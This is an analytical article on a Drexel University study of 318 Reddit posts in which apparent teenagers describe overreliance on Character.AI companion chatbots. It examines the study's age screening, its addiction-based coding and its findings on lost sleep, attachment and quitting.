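# The Drexel study of teenagers' dependence on AI companion chatbots

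## Companion chatbots and the idea of behavioral addiction

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied 318 Reddit posts by people who appeared to be between 13 and 17 and felt they relied too much on AI characters. The posts came from the forum for Character.AI, a platform where people chat with such characters. The team, led from Drexel University in Philadelphia, presented the study in April 2026 in Barcelona at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. According to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, the first author, Mohammad Namvarpour, is a doctoral student in Afsaneh Razi's laboratory, which led the research. The other authors were Brandon Brofsky and Jessica Medina, graduate students at Drexel, and Mamtaj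 Akter of the New York Institute of Technology. They found mainly that teenagers often came to the chatbots for emotional support or creative play, and that this use could then deepen into an attachment with the features of a behavioral addiction. The teenagers wrote of lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. The researchers prefer to call this pattern "overreliance", meaning use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts daily life.

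### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Whether a chatbot becomes a companion depends partly on what its maker builds around the model and partly on how the user treats it. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, defines companion chatbots as those designed and marketed to provide emotional support or social interaction, and general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, as those meant mainly to help with a broad range of tasks. One of the bills that prompted the report was more specific about how companion chatbots work, describing software that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and sustaining personal dialogue.

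Companion apps differ from task assistants first in their use of a persona. A task assistant asked to repair a paragraph returns the repaired paragraph, while a companion app presents a character with a name, a temperament and often a face, which the software maintains from one message to the next. Roleplay builds on this by having the user and the character write a scene together, turn by turn. Because there is no task to complete, there is no obvious point at which to stop. Memory allows the character to return to yesterday's quarrel or ask how an exam went. The character is also always available, replying within seconds even at three in the morning.

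None of these features is unique to companion chatbots. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a suggestion for a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. In that example, memory still serves a practical task. When the French company Mistral AI asked people what they wanted from memory in its own assistant, one answered, "I need a hammer, not a friend" (*Make Memory work for you*, 2025). Many people do want a friend, though, and some use general-purpose assistants as one. JCOTS cites a British survey in which teenagers who used AI companions most often named ChatGPT as their preferred one, and the commission's staff concluded that the distinction between companions and general-purpose assistants has little meaning for lawmakers. A workable definition therefore has to consider how people use a product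 as well as how it is marketed: a companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people build or use for an ongoing social relationship, such as friendship, romance or roleplay.

Character.AI fits that definition wherever one draws the line. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. To create a character, a user describes its personality, writes the greeting that opens every chat, and may add sample dialogue to show how it should speak. According to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the creator can also give the character an avatar and a voice, and can keep it private or publish it. Users can instead pick characters that other people have made, many of them modeled on film and game heroes or celebrities. They can type, send voice messages,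 place a call, or join a group chat with several characters and people. The regulator records the company's marketing slogan as "AI that feels alive", while Namvarpour and colleagues quote the more sober phrase "interactive entertainment" from its website.

The Drexel researchers chose Character.AI because of its age limit and because it is one of the most widely used platforms of its kind. When they collected the posts, its terms of service allowed users aged 13 or older, or 16 or older in the European Union, so the teenagers in the study did not need to lie about their age to sign up. Replika and Nomi, two other well-known companion apps, officially restrict use to adults.

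Character.AI has changed since those posts were written. The company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after the researchers had finished collecting posts, and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on November 5, announced that the court had approved bidding procedures for a sale of all or nearly all the company's assets. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that Disney had by then agreed to buy some of them for that amount. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that the consumer platform could close altogether if nobody buys the core business.

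### Behavioral addiction and its six components

Psychiatry developed its concept of addiction from drug and alcohol use. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction*, a 2026 paper, lists the usual elements as losing control over the use of a substance, continuing to use it despite the damage, and putting it ahead of other rewards and meaningful activities. A behavioral addiction has the same elements, with an activity in place of the substance. Gambling is the longest-accepted example.

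Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize one standard explanation of how an activity can become addictive without a drug in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Two kinds of reinforcement keep the behavior going. The activity can bring something pleasant, as when a player wins a match (positive reinforcement), or remove something unpleasant, as when the player forgets for two hours that nobody spoke to him at school (negative reinforcement). Negative reinforcement may matter more for companion chatbots, because a lonely person who opens the app gets relief at once.

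Games, phones and social media are ordinary parts of teenage life, so time spent on them does not by itself show that someone has a problem. Namvarpour and colleagues explain that researchers look instead for loss of control, use as an emotional escape, and effects on daily life. To make those signs specific, the Drexel team used the components model of Mark Griffiths, a British psychologist known for his work on gambling and gaming. The definitions of the model's six parts below follow the summary by Shen and colleagues, and each is followed by an invented example from gaming.

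1. Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts. A boy sits through a history lesson planning his next raid.
2. Mood modification: the person uses the activity to change how he or she feels. He logs on after every argument with his father, because it calms him.
3. Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect. One hour in the evening used to be enough, and now four hours leave him restless.
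4. Withdrawal: bad feelings arise when something cuts the activity short. On a camping trip without a signal he is irritable and low.
5. Conflict: the activity interferes with the rest of life. He drops football, his marks fall, and he quarrels with his parents about both.
6. Relapse: attempts to cut down fail. He deletes the game on Sunday and reinstalls it on Thursday.

Two of these terms change a little when Namvarpour and colleagues apply them to chatbots. Drexel University describes conflict as wanting to keep talking to the bot while feeling bad about how much one does so. Griffiths's account allows for this kind of inner struggle, alongside quarrels with others and neglected duties. Drexel's description of salience, as a deepening emotional attachment to the bots in place of people, departs further from Griffiths's account. A player can think about a game all day without being attached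 to anyone in it, so counting salience among chatbot users by this definition partly measures affection.

### Gaming in the diagnostic manuals

The six components, as summarized above, describe a pattern but set no minimum duration or threshold of harm. Clinicians need both and take them from two manuals, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). Gaming is the behavior most similar to chatbot use that either manual covers.

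ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, includes gaming disorder as a full diagnosis. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: the person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair functioning, for instance in family life, school or work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

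DSM-5, which came out in 2013, and its later text revision are more cautious. Gambling disorder is the only behavioral addiction they accept as an established diagnosis. Internet gaming disorder appears in a separate section for conditions that need further research, and it was still there when the association published American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) in May. The American Psychiatric Association lists nine proposed symptoms:

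- preoccupation with gaming
- withdrawal symptoms such as sadness, anxiety or irritability
- tolerance
- failed attempts to cut down or quit
- loss of interest in other activities
- continued play despite problems
- deceiving family members or others about the time spent
- playing to relieve bad moods such as guilt or hopelessness
- having put at risk or lost a job or relationship

A diagnosis would require five or more of these within a year, and significant impairment or distress. The proposal covers only gaming and expressly excludes general internet use, social media and smartphones.

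Most of Griffiths's model appears in the American list. Preoccupation is the same as salience, failed attempts to quit correspond to relapse, and tolerance and withdrawal are in both. The much shorter WHO definition leaves out tolerance, withdrawal and mood and covers only control, priority and harm. The model can still give a different result from both manuals. For example, a fourteen-year-old who swears off a game, misses it badly and reinstalls it after a week has shown withdrawal and relapse in Griffiths's sense, but on those facts alone she would not meet either manual's definition of a gaming problem.

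*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's literature review from May, states that no condition related to chatbot use is an established disorder in either diagnostic manual. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a scoping review from July 2026, likewise reports no official diagnosis for addiction to social chatbots. Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, compared chatbots to addictive drugs in Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), but judged it "far too early" to add chatbot diagnoses because there were so few systematic studies. When the Drexel study matches a teenager's post to withdrawal or relapse, it is therefore applying a research model that doesn't correspond to any recognized diagnosis.

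### Parasocial relationships

Gaming is also an imperfect comparison because people do not usually fall in love with a game. Vasiliu says that games revolve around achievement, competition and mastery, while companions revolve around emotional connection and validation. Social media is a closer comparison, but users post to many people and cannot know who will respond, whereas a chatbot conversation is private and the chatbot always answers. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, which psychiatric researchers also published in 2026, adds that such a conversation carries very little interpersonal risk. A shy teenager can confess something to a character without fear that classmates will find out.

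For the emotional side, Namvarpour and colleagues use the concept of the parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure or fictional character who does not know the person exists. A girl who has watched a singer's interviews for years may feel that she knows him, look to him for comfort and grieve when he leaves the band. Such bonds are common in adolescence, when young people try out identities and look for figures to admire. They are often benign, and can improve mood and ease loneliness. The research the paper reviews also links intense bonds, especially among isolated teenagers, to social withdrawal, obsessive checking and harsh self-judgment.

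The concept only partly fits a chatbot. The girl's bond with the singer is one-sided in two ways. He speaks to an audience, never to her, and he has never heard of her, though she cares about him. A companion chatbot does speak to its user. The character answers her in particular, uses her name, refers to what she said last week and adjusts its tone to her mood. Her care is still not returned, at least in the view of the Drexel researchers, who hold that the software only simulates care. But she no longer has the usual evidence of this, which is silence from the other side, and has to remember it without that evidence.

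Researchers designed the standard questionnaires on parasocial bonds for television and other media that cannot reply, and Namvarpour and colleagues argue that these questionnaires do not suit chatbots, which can. A fan who says "he understands me" about a singer is imagining it, but a teenager who says it about a chatbot may be accurately reporting that its replies fitted what she had told it. Namvarpour and colleagues want new measures that would cover attachment, trust, conflict and even hostility toward AI characters. In their own study, they sorted the teenagers' accounts of heavy use by the six components of behavioral addiction, and used the parasocial literature only to interpret the attachments they found there.

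## How the study selected and coded 318 Reddit posts

Before sorting posts by component, the Drexel researchers had to find posts by teenagers who felt they used Character.AI too much. They began with 6,133 posts and ended with 318. *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) first described this process in July 2025, nine months before the conference. It was a preprint, a version that researchers make public before formal publication.

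### Searching the forum

Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, where people usually write under pseudonyms. The team used PullPush, a search service for Reddit posts, to search r/CharacterAI for posts from January 1, 2023 to April 8, 2025. The subreddit had more than 2.5 million active members, by the team's account.

The researchers first searched for addict\*, dependant, dependent, obsess\*, attach\* and rely\*. The asterisk stands for any ending, so addict\* finds "addicted" and "addiction". After reading some of the results, they added terms that kept appearing: quit, social life, craving, unhealthy, escaping, and the phrase "I can't live without". The researchers avoid the word "addiction" because of its stigma, but the teenagers used it about themselves.

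A word search of this kind misses some relevant posts and returns some irrelevant ones. Read literally, rely\* matches "relying" but not "relied" or "reliance", while attach\* also matches posts that mention an attached screenshot. But the team only needed enough relevant posts to see what kinds of experience the teenagers described.

Namvarpour and colleagues then cleaned the data, but their published numbers do not add up. They report removing 746 of the 6,133 posts, "including" 428 duplicates and 170 that Reddit showed as removed or deleted. Removing 746 would leave 5,387 posts, but they carry forward 5,535, which is the number left after removing only the 598 posts in those two groups. The 746 is probably a slip, since the later steps all start from 5,535, and it has no visible effect on the results.

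| Step | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Word search of r/CharacterAI | 6,133 |
| After cleaning | 5,535 |
| After the age screen by GPT-4o mini | 497 |
| After the researchers' own reading | 318 |

### Deciding who was a teenager

Reddit does not show users' ages, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to pick out writers aged 13 to 17 from the 5,535 posts. Their instructions, printed in an appendix, were for the model to list clues to each writer's age and score each clue from 1 to 5 for how strongly it suggested a teenager. The model was to count only clues scoring 4 or 5 and to ignore slang, dramatics and informal language. It was then to label the writer a teenager if several strong clues agreed, or if the post "explicitly states their age or suggests they are a teen".

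That last phrase is looser than the rest. The instructions also give references to school as an example of a clue, so a post about homework and a strict mother could pass without any mention of age, whether its writer was fifteen or eighteen and in the last year of high school. The four sample posts in the instructions give little help with such cases, and none comes from someone just over the limit. One writer says they are sixteen and another says they are a minor, and the model should accept both posts. It should reject the other two, one of which mentions work and family obligations and the other only feeling overwhelmed by responsibilities.

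The writers appeared to be teenagers, but not all of them stated their age. Some did, including two quoted writers who are 14 and 15. For others, the model or the researchers inferred it. One writer quoted in the preprint mentions having dropped out of school at 15, which does not reveal how old that person was when posting, though the rest of the post may have. In the abstract of the conference paper, Namvarpour and colleagues describe the users as having "self-disclosed" their ages, and Drexel University describes them as "identifying themselves as 13 to 17 years old".

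Even a stated age can be false. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026), a study of young people's Reddit posts over 13 years, cites earlier work in which many minors admitted falsifying their age online. The researchers could check some ages by comparing a user's posts over time, since a user who gives an age of 15 in 2014 should be about 16 a year later. They dropped 145 accounts whose stated ages conflicted. The Drexel screen used only the text of each post, so it could not catch such conflicts. It would have excluded a fifteen-year-old who claimed to be nineteen and included an adult who claimed to be fifteen.

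### What a kappa of 0.74 means

To test the model, the first author read 100 randomly chosen posts, marked each as written by a teenager or not, and compared these answers with the model's. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74.

Kappa exists because simple agreement can mislead. Suppose that teenagers wrote 10 of the 100 posts. A program that answered "not a teenager" every time would agree with a careful human reader on 90 of them without having found a single teenager. Kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, is

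κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of items on which the two raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. For the program that always says no, Po and Pe are both 0.90, and kappa is 0.

Now suppose that the human reader and the model each mark 10 of the 100 posts as teenage. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the model accepted 9 percent of the full set. If both handed out their labels at random, they would agree on "teenage" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the posts and on "not teenage" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so Pe is 0.82. A kappa of 0.74 then requires

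Po = 0.82 + 0.74 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.95

or about 95 agreements in 100 posts. Because the reader and the model marked equal numbers, their disagreements must split evenly: the model missed roughly two teenage posts and wrongly included roughly two others. Whole posts do not fit the figure exactly. Four disagreements give a kappa of 0.78 and six give 0.67, which also shows how far a couple of posts can move the result in a sample this small.

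On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical paper that uses the scale to compare readings of shoulder fractures, acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. The kind of mistake matters more here than the label. If the human reader had marked 13 posts as teenagers' and the model only 8 of those 13, kappa would again be 0.74, and the model would have missed five teenagers and let in no adults. If the counts were swapped, kappa would be the same, but five of the model's 13 "teenagers" would be wrong. That mistake is worse because it puts adults' experiences into a study of adolescents, while missing teenagers only makes the sample smaller. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi report in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) that when the same group later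 tested this kind of screening on 1,000 posts, it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts, the safer kind of error, but was right about 95 percent of those it accepted, though the test used a different set of posts.

The first author also did not know the writers' ages and had to judge them from the same text. The kappa of 0.74 therefore measures only how far the two readers agreed about what a post implied, and it cannot show how often both were wrong.

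*What Parents Can See* (2026), which compared parents' and teenagers' posts about AI companions, tested its screen more thoroughly than the Drexel team did. Half of its test sample came from posts that the model had accepted and half from posts that it had rejected. Human annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and their final labels matched the model's with a kappa of 0.823. Because a sample built this way contains many accepted posts, it gives a much firmer estimate of how many were accepted wrongly. A random hundred posts would have given the Drexel team perhaps ten accepted ones. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the other model had to recognize a topic, which is usually clearer from a post than the writer's age.

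While analyzing the 497 posts that the model had accepted, the Drexel team removed 179 of them, more than a third, as irrelevant. Reading the posts could identify an obvious adult or a joking use of "addicted", but it could not determine a poster's age if the text gave no indication of it. The remaining 318 posts came from 291 user IDs, at least 264 of which contributed exactly one post, so no small group of prolific posters dominates the set. The paper's percentages are still shares of posts rather than people.

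### From posts to themes

The team then used thematic analysis, in which researchers read texts closely, label passages with codes and group the codes into themes. The team wanted to know why the teenagers had started using Character.AI, how their descriptions matched behavioral addiction, and why they cut down or stopped.

For the questions about starting and stopping, the researchers coded inductively, taking their categories from the posts instead of a list made beforehand. When several writers mentioned having nobody to talk to, for example, the team created the code "Loneliness or Social Isolation" and grouped it with related codes under emotional and psychological support. For the question about addiction, they worked deductively, using Griffiths's six components as fixed themes, but developed the more specific codes under each component inductively from the posts.

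One post could receive codes for several questions. In an invented example, a girl writes that she started chatting because nobody at her new school spoke to her, that she keeps trying to quit and has reinstalled the app three times, and that she has hardly opened it since joining the drama club. Her reason for starting would be coded as loneliness, the reinstalling as relapse, and the drama club as "New Social Interactions", one of the codes for cutting down. A post could also receive several codes for the same question. The preprint's counts for the addiction codes add up to 394 across only 318 posts, so the percentages cannot be added to get a share of posts.

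The researchers met repeatedly to clarify definitions, merge overlapping codes and settle differences. The first author alone then applied the final codebook, the list of codes with their definitions, to all the posts. The team measured how well a human and a model agreed about age, but reports no score for how well two people would agree on codes such as relapse or withdrawal.

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, describe the need for inter-rater reliability measures in qualitative work as an "oft-debated question". Researchers who treat coding as interpretation may see little use in having a second person reproduce the same labels, because they value what a close reader notices and how well the quoted passages support it. That is a fair defense of the Drexel paper's themes, but a weaker one of the number and percentage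 it reports for each code, since those depend on how one person decided which posts fit.

Some posts could be coded in more than one way. "Frustrated about their own use" and "Feels Shame" are separate codes, but a post by a teenager who calls herself pathetic for still using the app might fit either or both. The codebook also counts anger at updates that removed or restricted features as withdrawal. A second coder might have read some of those posts as ordinary product complaints, but the study didn't have one, so it is unknown how much the counts would change.

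The preprint includes a positionality statement describing how the researchers' backgrounds may have affected the work. They all come from computer science and human-computer interaction, and none has formal training in psychology, which they give as their reason for applying the addiction model without adapting it. Their coding still changed the model, since all five codes under salience except "Obsessive Use" concern attachment to bots or the loss of human relationships. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which examines 919 computing publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that positionality statements can become a formality that draws attention away from the interpretive work. Here the statement is useful because it explains why the team used an existing psychological model, but readers still need to look at the codes to see how the team applied it.

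### What the 318 posts can and cannot show

Even without a random sample, the posts can show that an experience exists. If many people who appear to be teenagers independently describe deleting the app and coming back, some teenagers very probably do this. The posts can also reveal reasons and consequences that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

The 318 posts cannot show how common dependence on Character.AI is among teenagers. The team searched for words related to dependence, so the sample includes hardly anyone who uses Character.AI happily or with indifference. To estimate how common dependence is, we would need to know how likely a struggling teenager is to write about it in that forum, in words the search would catch.

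| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who rely on the app too much | 1% | 20% |
| Number who rely on it too much | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of those whose posts reach the sample | 3.18% | 0.159% |
| Posts in the sample | 318 | 318 |

Overreliance is twenty times as common in population B, but its members are a twentieth as likely to write a post that ends up in the study. Researchers would get the same 318 posts from either population. Reading the posts more carefully would not help them tell the two apart, because the populations differ in the people who never posted.

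The same problem affects comparisons within the sample. Writers who use the word "quit" are often describing an attempt to stop, which is where signs of withdrawal and relapse appear. Searching for "unhealthy" finds people who disapprove of their own use, which the researchers count as conflict, and searching for attach\* finds the bonds that they count as salience. But a boy who writes that an hour used to be enough and that he is now on the app until dawn describes tolerance almost perfectly without using any of the search terms. How often each component appears therefore depends partly on the choice of search terms. The presence of all six components in the collection also does not mean that any one teenager showed all six.

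The study also cannot establish whether using companions caused the problems that teenagers describe. A teenager who writes that her grades fell after she began using the app may well be right, but she may also have been depressed before she started, and her post gives no independent record of which came first. The study has no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use companions.

Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only English posts on one platform and had no verified information on the writers' age, gender or background. People who recognize that they have a problem and like to write about it in public are probably overrepresented, and the posts contain only what their writers chose to disclose. The researchers add that the addiction model may have oversimplified the emotions involved, and they recommend surveys, interviews and comparisons across platforms.

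The researchers also defend their use of Reddit posts. They argue that Reddit users may be more candid than teenagers in an interview because they write anonymously and when they choose, and that they may remember events better because they write sooner afterward. The argument about candor is persuasive for a subject as embarrassing as a romance with a chatbot, although anonymity also makes it easier to invent stories. The argument about memory holds for posts written during a bad week, but it is less convincing for posts that look back over months to explain how the habit began. The study's account of why teenagers started using the chatbots depends partly on such recollections.

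The researchers' other defense is that they reached theoretical saturation, the point at which reading more material stops producing new themes, even though they probably did not find every relevant post. Saturation supports the claim that their list of themes covers what people write in posts like these. It doesn't show how common the themes are, or that the list applies to teenagers whose posts the search would never have found.

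### Ethics and the wording of the quotations

The researchers did not ask the teenagers for consent. Their university's review board, which oversees research on people, decided the project did not count as human subjects research because the posts were public and the team had no contact with the writers. According to the preprint, the researchers found nothing that called for immediate intervention, such as a disclosure of self-harm or violence, though many posts showed psychological vulnerability.

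The team anonymized and paraphrased the excerpts to make it harder to trace a post to its writer. This is a sensible protection for minors, since anyone can paste an exact sentence into a search engine and find the account behind it. It also means that the sentences in quotation marks may not be the teenagers' exact words. Some excerpts keep slips of grammar that suggest light editing, while others read very smoothly. The excerpts are good evidence of what a writer reported, but not a sound basis for an argument that depends on a particular word.

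### Changes between the preprint and the conference paper

The conference paper appeared in the CHI proceedings on April 13, 2026. Its title is plainer than the preprint's, but it covers the same 318 posts and three research questions. The largest addition is the CARE framework, a set of design principles for companion chatbots. The preprint's recommendations on emotional support, attachment and moderation were looser, and many of them reappear in the framework.

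The researchers also expanded their discussion of limitations. The preprint does not include the defense of Reddit posts as candid, the claim of saturation, or the count of 291 user IDs. Because Character.AI had meanwhile restricted minors' access, the researchers added a discussion of how teenagers had reacted to the ban, using outside reports rather than new posts.

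## What the teenagers wrote

The first author coded the 318 posts for each of the study's three questions, on starting, addiction and quitting. The table lists every code that Namvarpour and colleagues report, with the number of posts that received it. The examples condense the researchers' paraphrased excerpts.

| Theme (total codings) | Code | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (76) | Coping mechanism | 39 | A high school student with ADHD uses it to deal with reality |
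| | Loneliness or isolation | 24 | Needed to talk, but lacked the courage to open up to anyone |
| | Mental health support | 13 | Saw no reason to keep going until finding the app |
| Creativity or entertainment (18) | Creative outlet | 10 | Makes stories with own characters without writing every line |
| | Entertainment | 8 | Imagines meeting an idol through celebrity bots |
| Conflict (171) | Frustrated about own use | 60 | Hates the app's effects but expects to go crazy without it |
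| | Puts Character.AI first | 40 | Spends school breaks and lunch on it, and has skipped classes |
| | Concerned about own use | 27 | Cannot stay off the site for more than an hour; asks for tips |
| | Feels shame | 18 | Keeps quiet about the habit for fear of being judged |
| | Withdrawal from hobbies | 16 | Stopped drawing and writing fan fiction |
| | Others are concerned | 10 | Family or friends worry about the amount of use |
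| Salience (144) | Attached to bots | 43 | Loved a character's virtual hugs; heartbroken when she turned cold |
| | Obsessive use | 30 | Lies in bed chatting, skips meals, thinks about the bots all day |
| | Replacing an emotional attachment | 25 | Began after a girlfriend ended the relationship |
| | Losing relationships | 24 | Stopped answering the friend who had shown them the app |
| | Bot as companion or real person | 22 | Has considered a character a girlfriend for months |
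| Withdrawal (33) | Upset about updates | 22 | Mourns several favorite characters after their deletion |
| | Trying similar sites | 6 | Tried other apps but misses the character left behind |
| | Thinking about it after quitting | 5 | Deleted the app and feels guilty of abandoning the characters |
| Tolerance (18) | Started out innocent | 13 | Used it now and then, then daily as depression set in |
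| | Increase in use | 5 | Reports 89 hours of screen time in one week |
| Relapse (15) | Describing relapse | 15 | Deletes the app and reinstalls it whenever feeling low |
| Mood modification (13) | Improves mood | 13 | Has bots say that they believe in the writer |
| Recognizing a problem (76) | Realization | 40 | Quit after spending a whole summer talking to AI |
| | Asking how to quit | 36 | Pleads for help to stop using bots in place of people |
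| Outside factors (35) | New social contact | 18 | Found a boyfriend and saw no more reason to roleplay with a bot |
| | Too censored | 17 | Left when the filters began to block even hugs |

### Reasons for using Character.AI

Of the 318 posts, 76 received a code for emotional and psychological support and 18 received one for creativity and entertainment, a ratio of about four to one. At least 224 posts, or 70 percent, gave no reason for using the app, and the number is higher if any post received both codes. Drexel University reports that about a quarter of the posts pointed to emotional or psychological support, but most of the rest gave no reason rather than a different one. The ratio may also be higher in these posts than among the teenagers who wrote them, since someone who first opened the app out of boredom has little cause to mention it when asking strangers for help.

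The teenagers often described specific kinds of support. One wrote about telling the chatbot things they could never tell anyone in real life. Another built a character to serve as a father and took comfort in him, and a third asked the forum whether it was healthy to rely on bots for missing parental guidance. Among the creative users, one was drawing fan art and working on a manga, a Japanese-style comic, that followed the storyline from the chats. But creative users could also find it hard to pull away, as one did because they kept imagining more.

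Namvarpour and colleagues present all this as the teenagers' reasons for starting, but several of the excerpts describe the present. One teenager calls the app an outlet and writes, "I go there to escape from everything." The codebook's definitions have the same ambiguity, since they cover teenagers who use Character.AI because they are lonely or bored, whenever that began. One of the clearest accounts of starting, by the teenager who turned to the app after a breakup, appears in the discussion of salience.

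The study mainly describes a sequence in which use that seemed harmless or helpful turns into dependence. In Drexel University's announcement, Mohammad Namvarpour says that many teenagers described this sequence. The code that records it most directly, "Started out innocent", covers 13 posts, or 4 percent. Other teenagers may have gone through the same thing without describing it in order, but the counts alone do not show that it was the usual path.

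### Lost sleep, falling grades and neglected friends

Of the 171 codings for conflict, 105 record teenagers' frustration, worry or shame about their own use. The other 66 concern changes that somebody else could have observed, such as neglected duties, abandoned hobbies and worried relatives.

The teenagers often wrote about school. One spent breaks and lunch on Character.AI, skipped classes for it, and asked how to stop. Another remembered getting straight A's and feeling confident about any project, but had since lost all motivation. A teenager who lay in bed skipping meals also reported a ruined sleep schedule, and others chatted late into the night. Among those whose friendships suffered, one still regretted ignoring the friend who had introduced them to the app. Another had tried to quit, felt empty, and now liked talking to bots more than to real people.

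The study doesn't count posts about lost sleep or falling grades separately. It includes them in broader codes such as putting Character.AI first (40 posts) and obsessive use (30), which also cover missed meals, neglected social activities and constant thoughts about the bots. Of these harms, only the loss of relationships has its own code, with 24 posts, or about one in thirteen. There is good evidence that some teenagers reported each harm, but the tables don't show which was most common.

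Besides late-night chatting, fear of losing a character could also cause sleeplessness. One teenager stayed awake before an update, afraid that a character they called their lover would be gone by morning. They wrote that they cried and begged him not to leave, and that both of them were terrified. The software had apparently been generating a frightened lover's replies as part of the role-play.

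The problem also doesn't always show in a student's grades. In the Drexel group's later study of 3,930 posts, Namvarpour and colleagues quote a student who did well in several hard classes but wasn't happy about it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

The 89 hours of screen time come from a single post. Over a week, that is almost 13 hours a day. Phones report screen time both for the whole device and for each app, and it's unclear from the excerpt which total the writer meant, so some of those hours may have gone to videos or messages. The Japanese news site ITmedia put the 89 hours at the front of a headline, *週89時間利用も……「AIキャラチャット」依存の10代たち 「やめたい」と思っても抜け出せないワケ* (山下, 2026), although the article correctly attributes them to one person.

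Namvarpour and colleagues write that many posts described heavy use, "often exceeding 15+ hours on the platform", but do not say over what period. Fifteen hours a week is about two hours a day, which would be unremarkable for a hobby, while fifteen hours a day would leave time for little except sleep. At least one other poster recalled spending more than ten hours a day on the app, so the collection does include extreme use, but these scattered figures are not enough to estimate an average.

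### Cutting down and quitting

In the largest code about quitting, with 40 posts, teenagers described realizing what the app was doing to their lives. They often imagined looking back on this time. A seventeen-year-old did not want their memories of that age to consist of chatting with AI and scrolling on Reddit, and others expected to be too embarrassed to tell future friends how they had spent their time. Another teenager had turned to romantic, parental and best-friend bots for contact they were too nervous to ask for in real life, but ended up feeling more isolated.

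In another 36 posts, teenagers asked for advice on how to quit. In the preprint's abstract, Namvarpour and colleagues write that overreliance "often ended" when teenagers reflected on the harm, returned to in-person social life or became frustrated with the platform's restrictions. That claim is too strong in the case of reflection, because people who ask how to quit usually haven't quit, and some of the teenagers who announced that they had stopped were only days into the attempt. The writer who gave up the app after a summer of talking to AI had quit about a week before posting. It is unknown whether that lasted, and the posts on relapse give some reason to doubt it.

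The 18 posts on new social contact are better evidence of an actual decline. Their writers had started seeing more of their friends, gone back to school, found a job or begun a relationship, and the urge to chat had faded, often without any decision to stop. In *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (2013), Mark Griffiths distinguishes primary addictions, in which people love the activity itself, from secondary addictions, in which they use it to deal with some other problem. He argues that a secondary addiction should diminish or disappear once that problem has been addressed. This may be what happens when a lonely teenager makes friends and loses interest in a chatbot. But the drop in chatbot use could also come first, because a teenager who spends less time on the app has more time to meet people.

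Another 17 posts blamed the platform's filters. The writer who had spent over ten hours a day on the app found that it "lost its spark" after the developers banned violent content. Another complained that even greeting a bot could break the rules. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that strict filters drove teenagers away without helping them understand or change the habits behind their use. That is plausible, and the six posts about trying similar sites lend it some support. But the researchers did not follow the writers afterward, so they cannot tell how many switched to another app and how many got bored and did something else.

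### How many posts could show all six components

Drexel University announced that the researchers had found evidence of all six components in the 318 posts. This is true of the posts taken together, but Griffiths's model is about individuals. Griffiths defines an addiction as a behavior that fulfils all six criteria. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)*, a paper on a questionnaire about social media use, applies the same rule, that all six components should be present before anyone concludes that a person suffers from addiction.

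At most 13 of the 318 posts, or 4 percent, showed all six components. Namvarpour and colleagues do not report how many components each post contained, but a post needs at least one code from every component to show all six. Mood modification has only one code, and the first author applied it to 13 posts. The real number could be zero, because the 13 posts about mood may not include any of the 15 about relapse.

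Conflict and salience account for 315 of the 394 codings, or 80 percent. Withdrawal, tolerance, relapse and mood modification together received the other 79, so at most 79 posts contained any of those four. At least 239 posts, three quarters of the collection, therefore had no component code other than conflict or salience. In the typical post, a teenager was unhappy about using the app so much, deeply attached to a character, or both.

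Namvarpour's summary in the announcement therefore slightly overstates the evidence. He names conflict, withdrawal and relapse as clear patterns, and takes them to suggest something more than frequent or enthusiastic use. Conflict is a clear pattern, but relapse appears in fewer than one post in twenty, and most of the withdrawal codings concern changes to the product, as the next part of this section explains.

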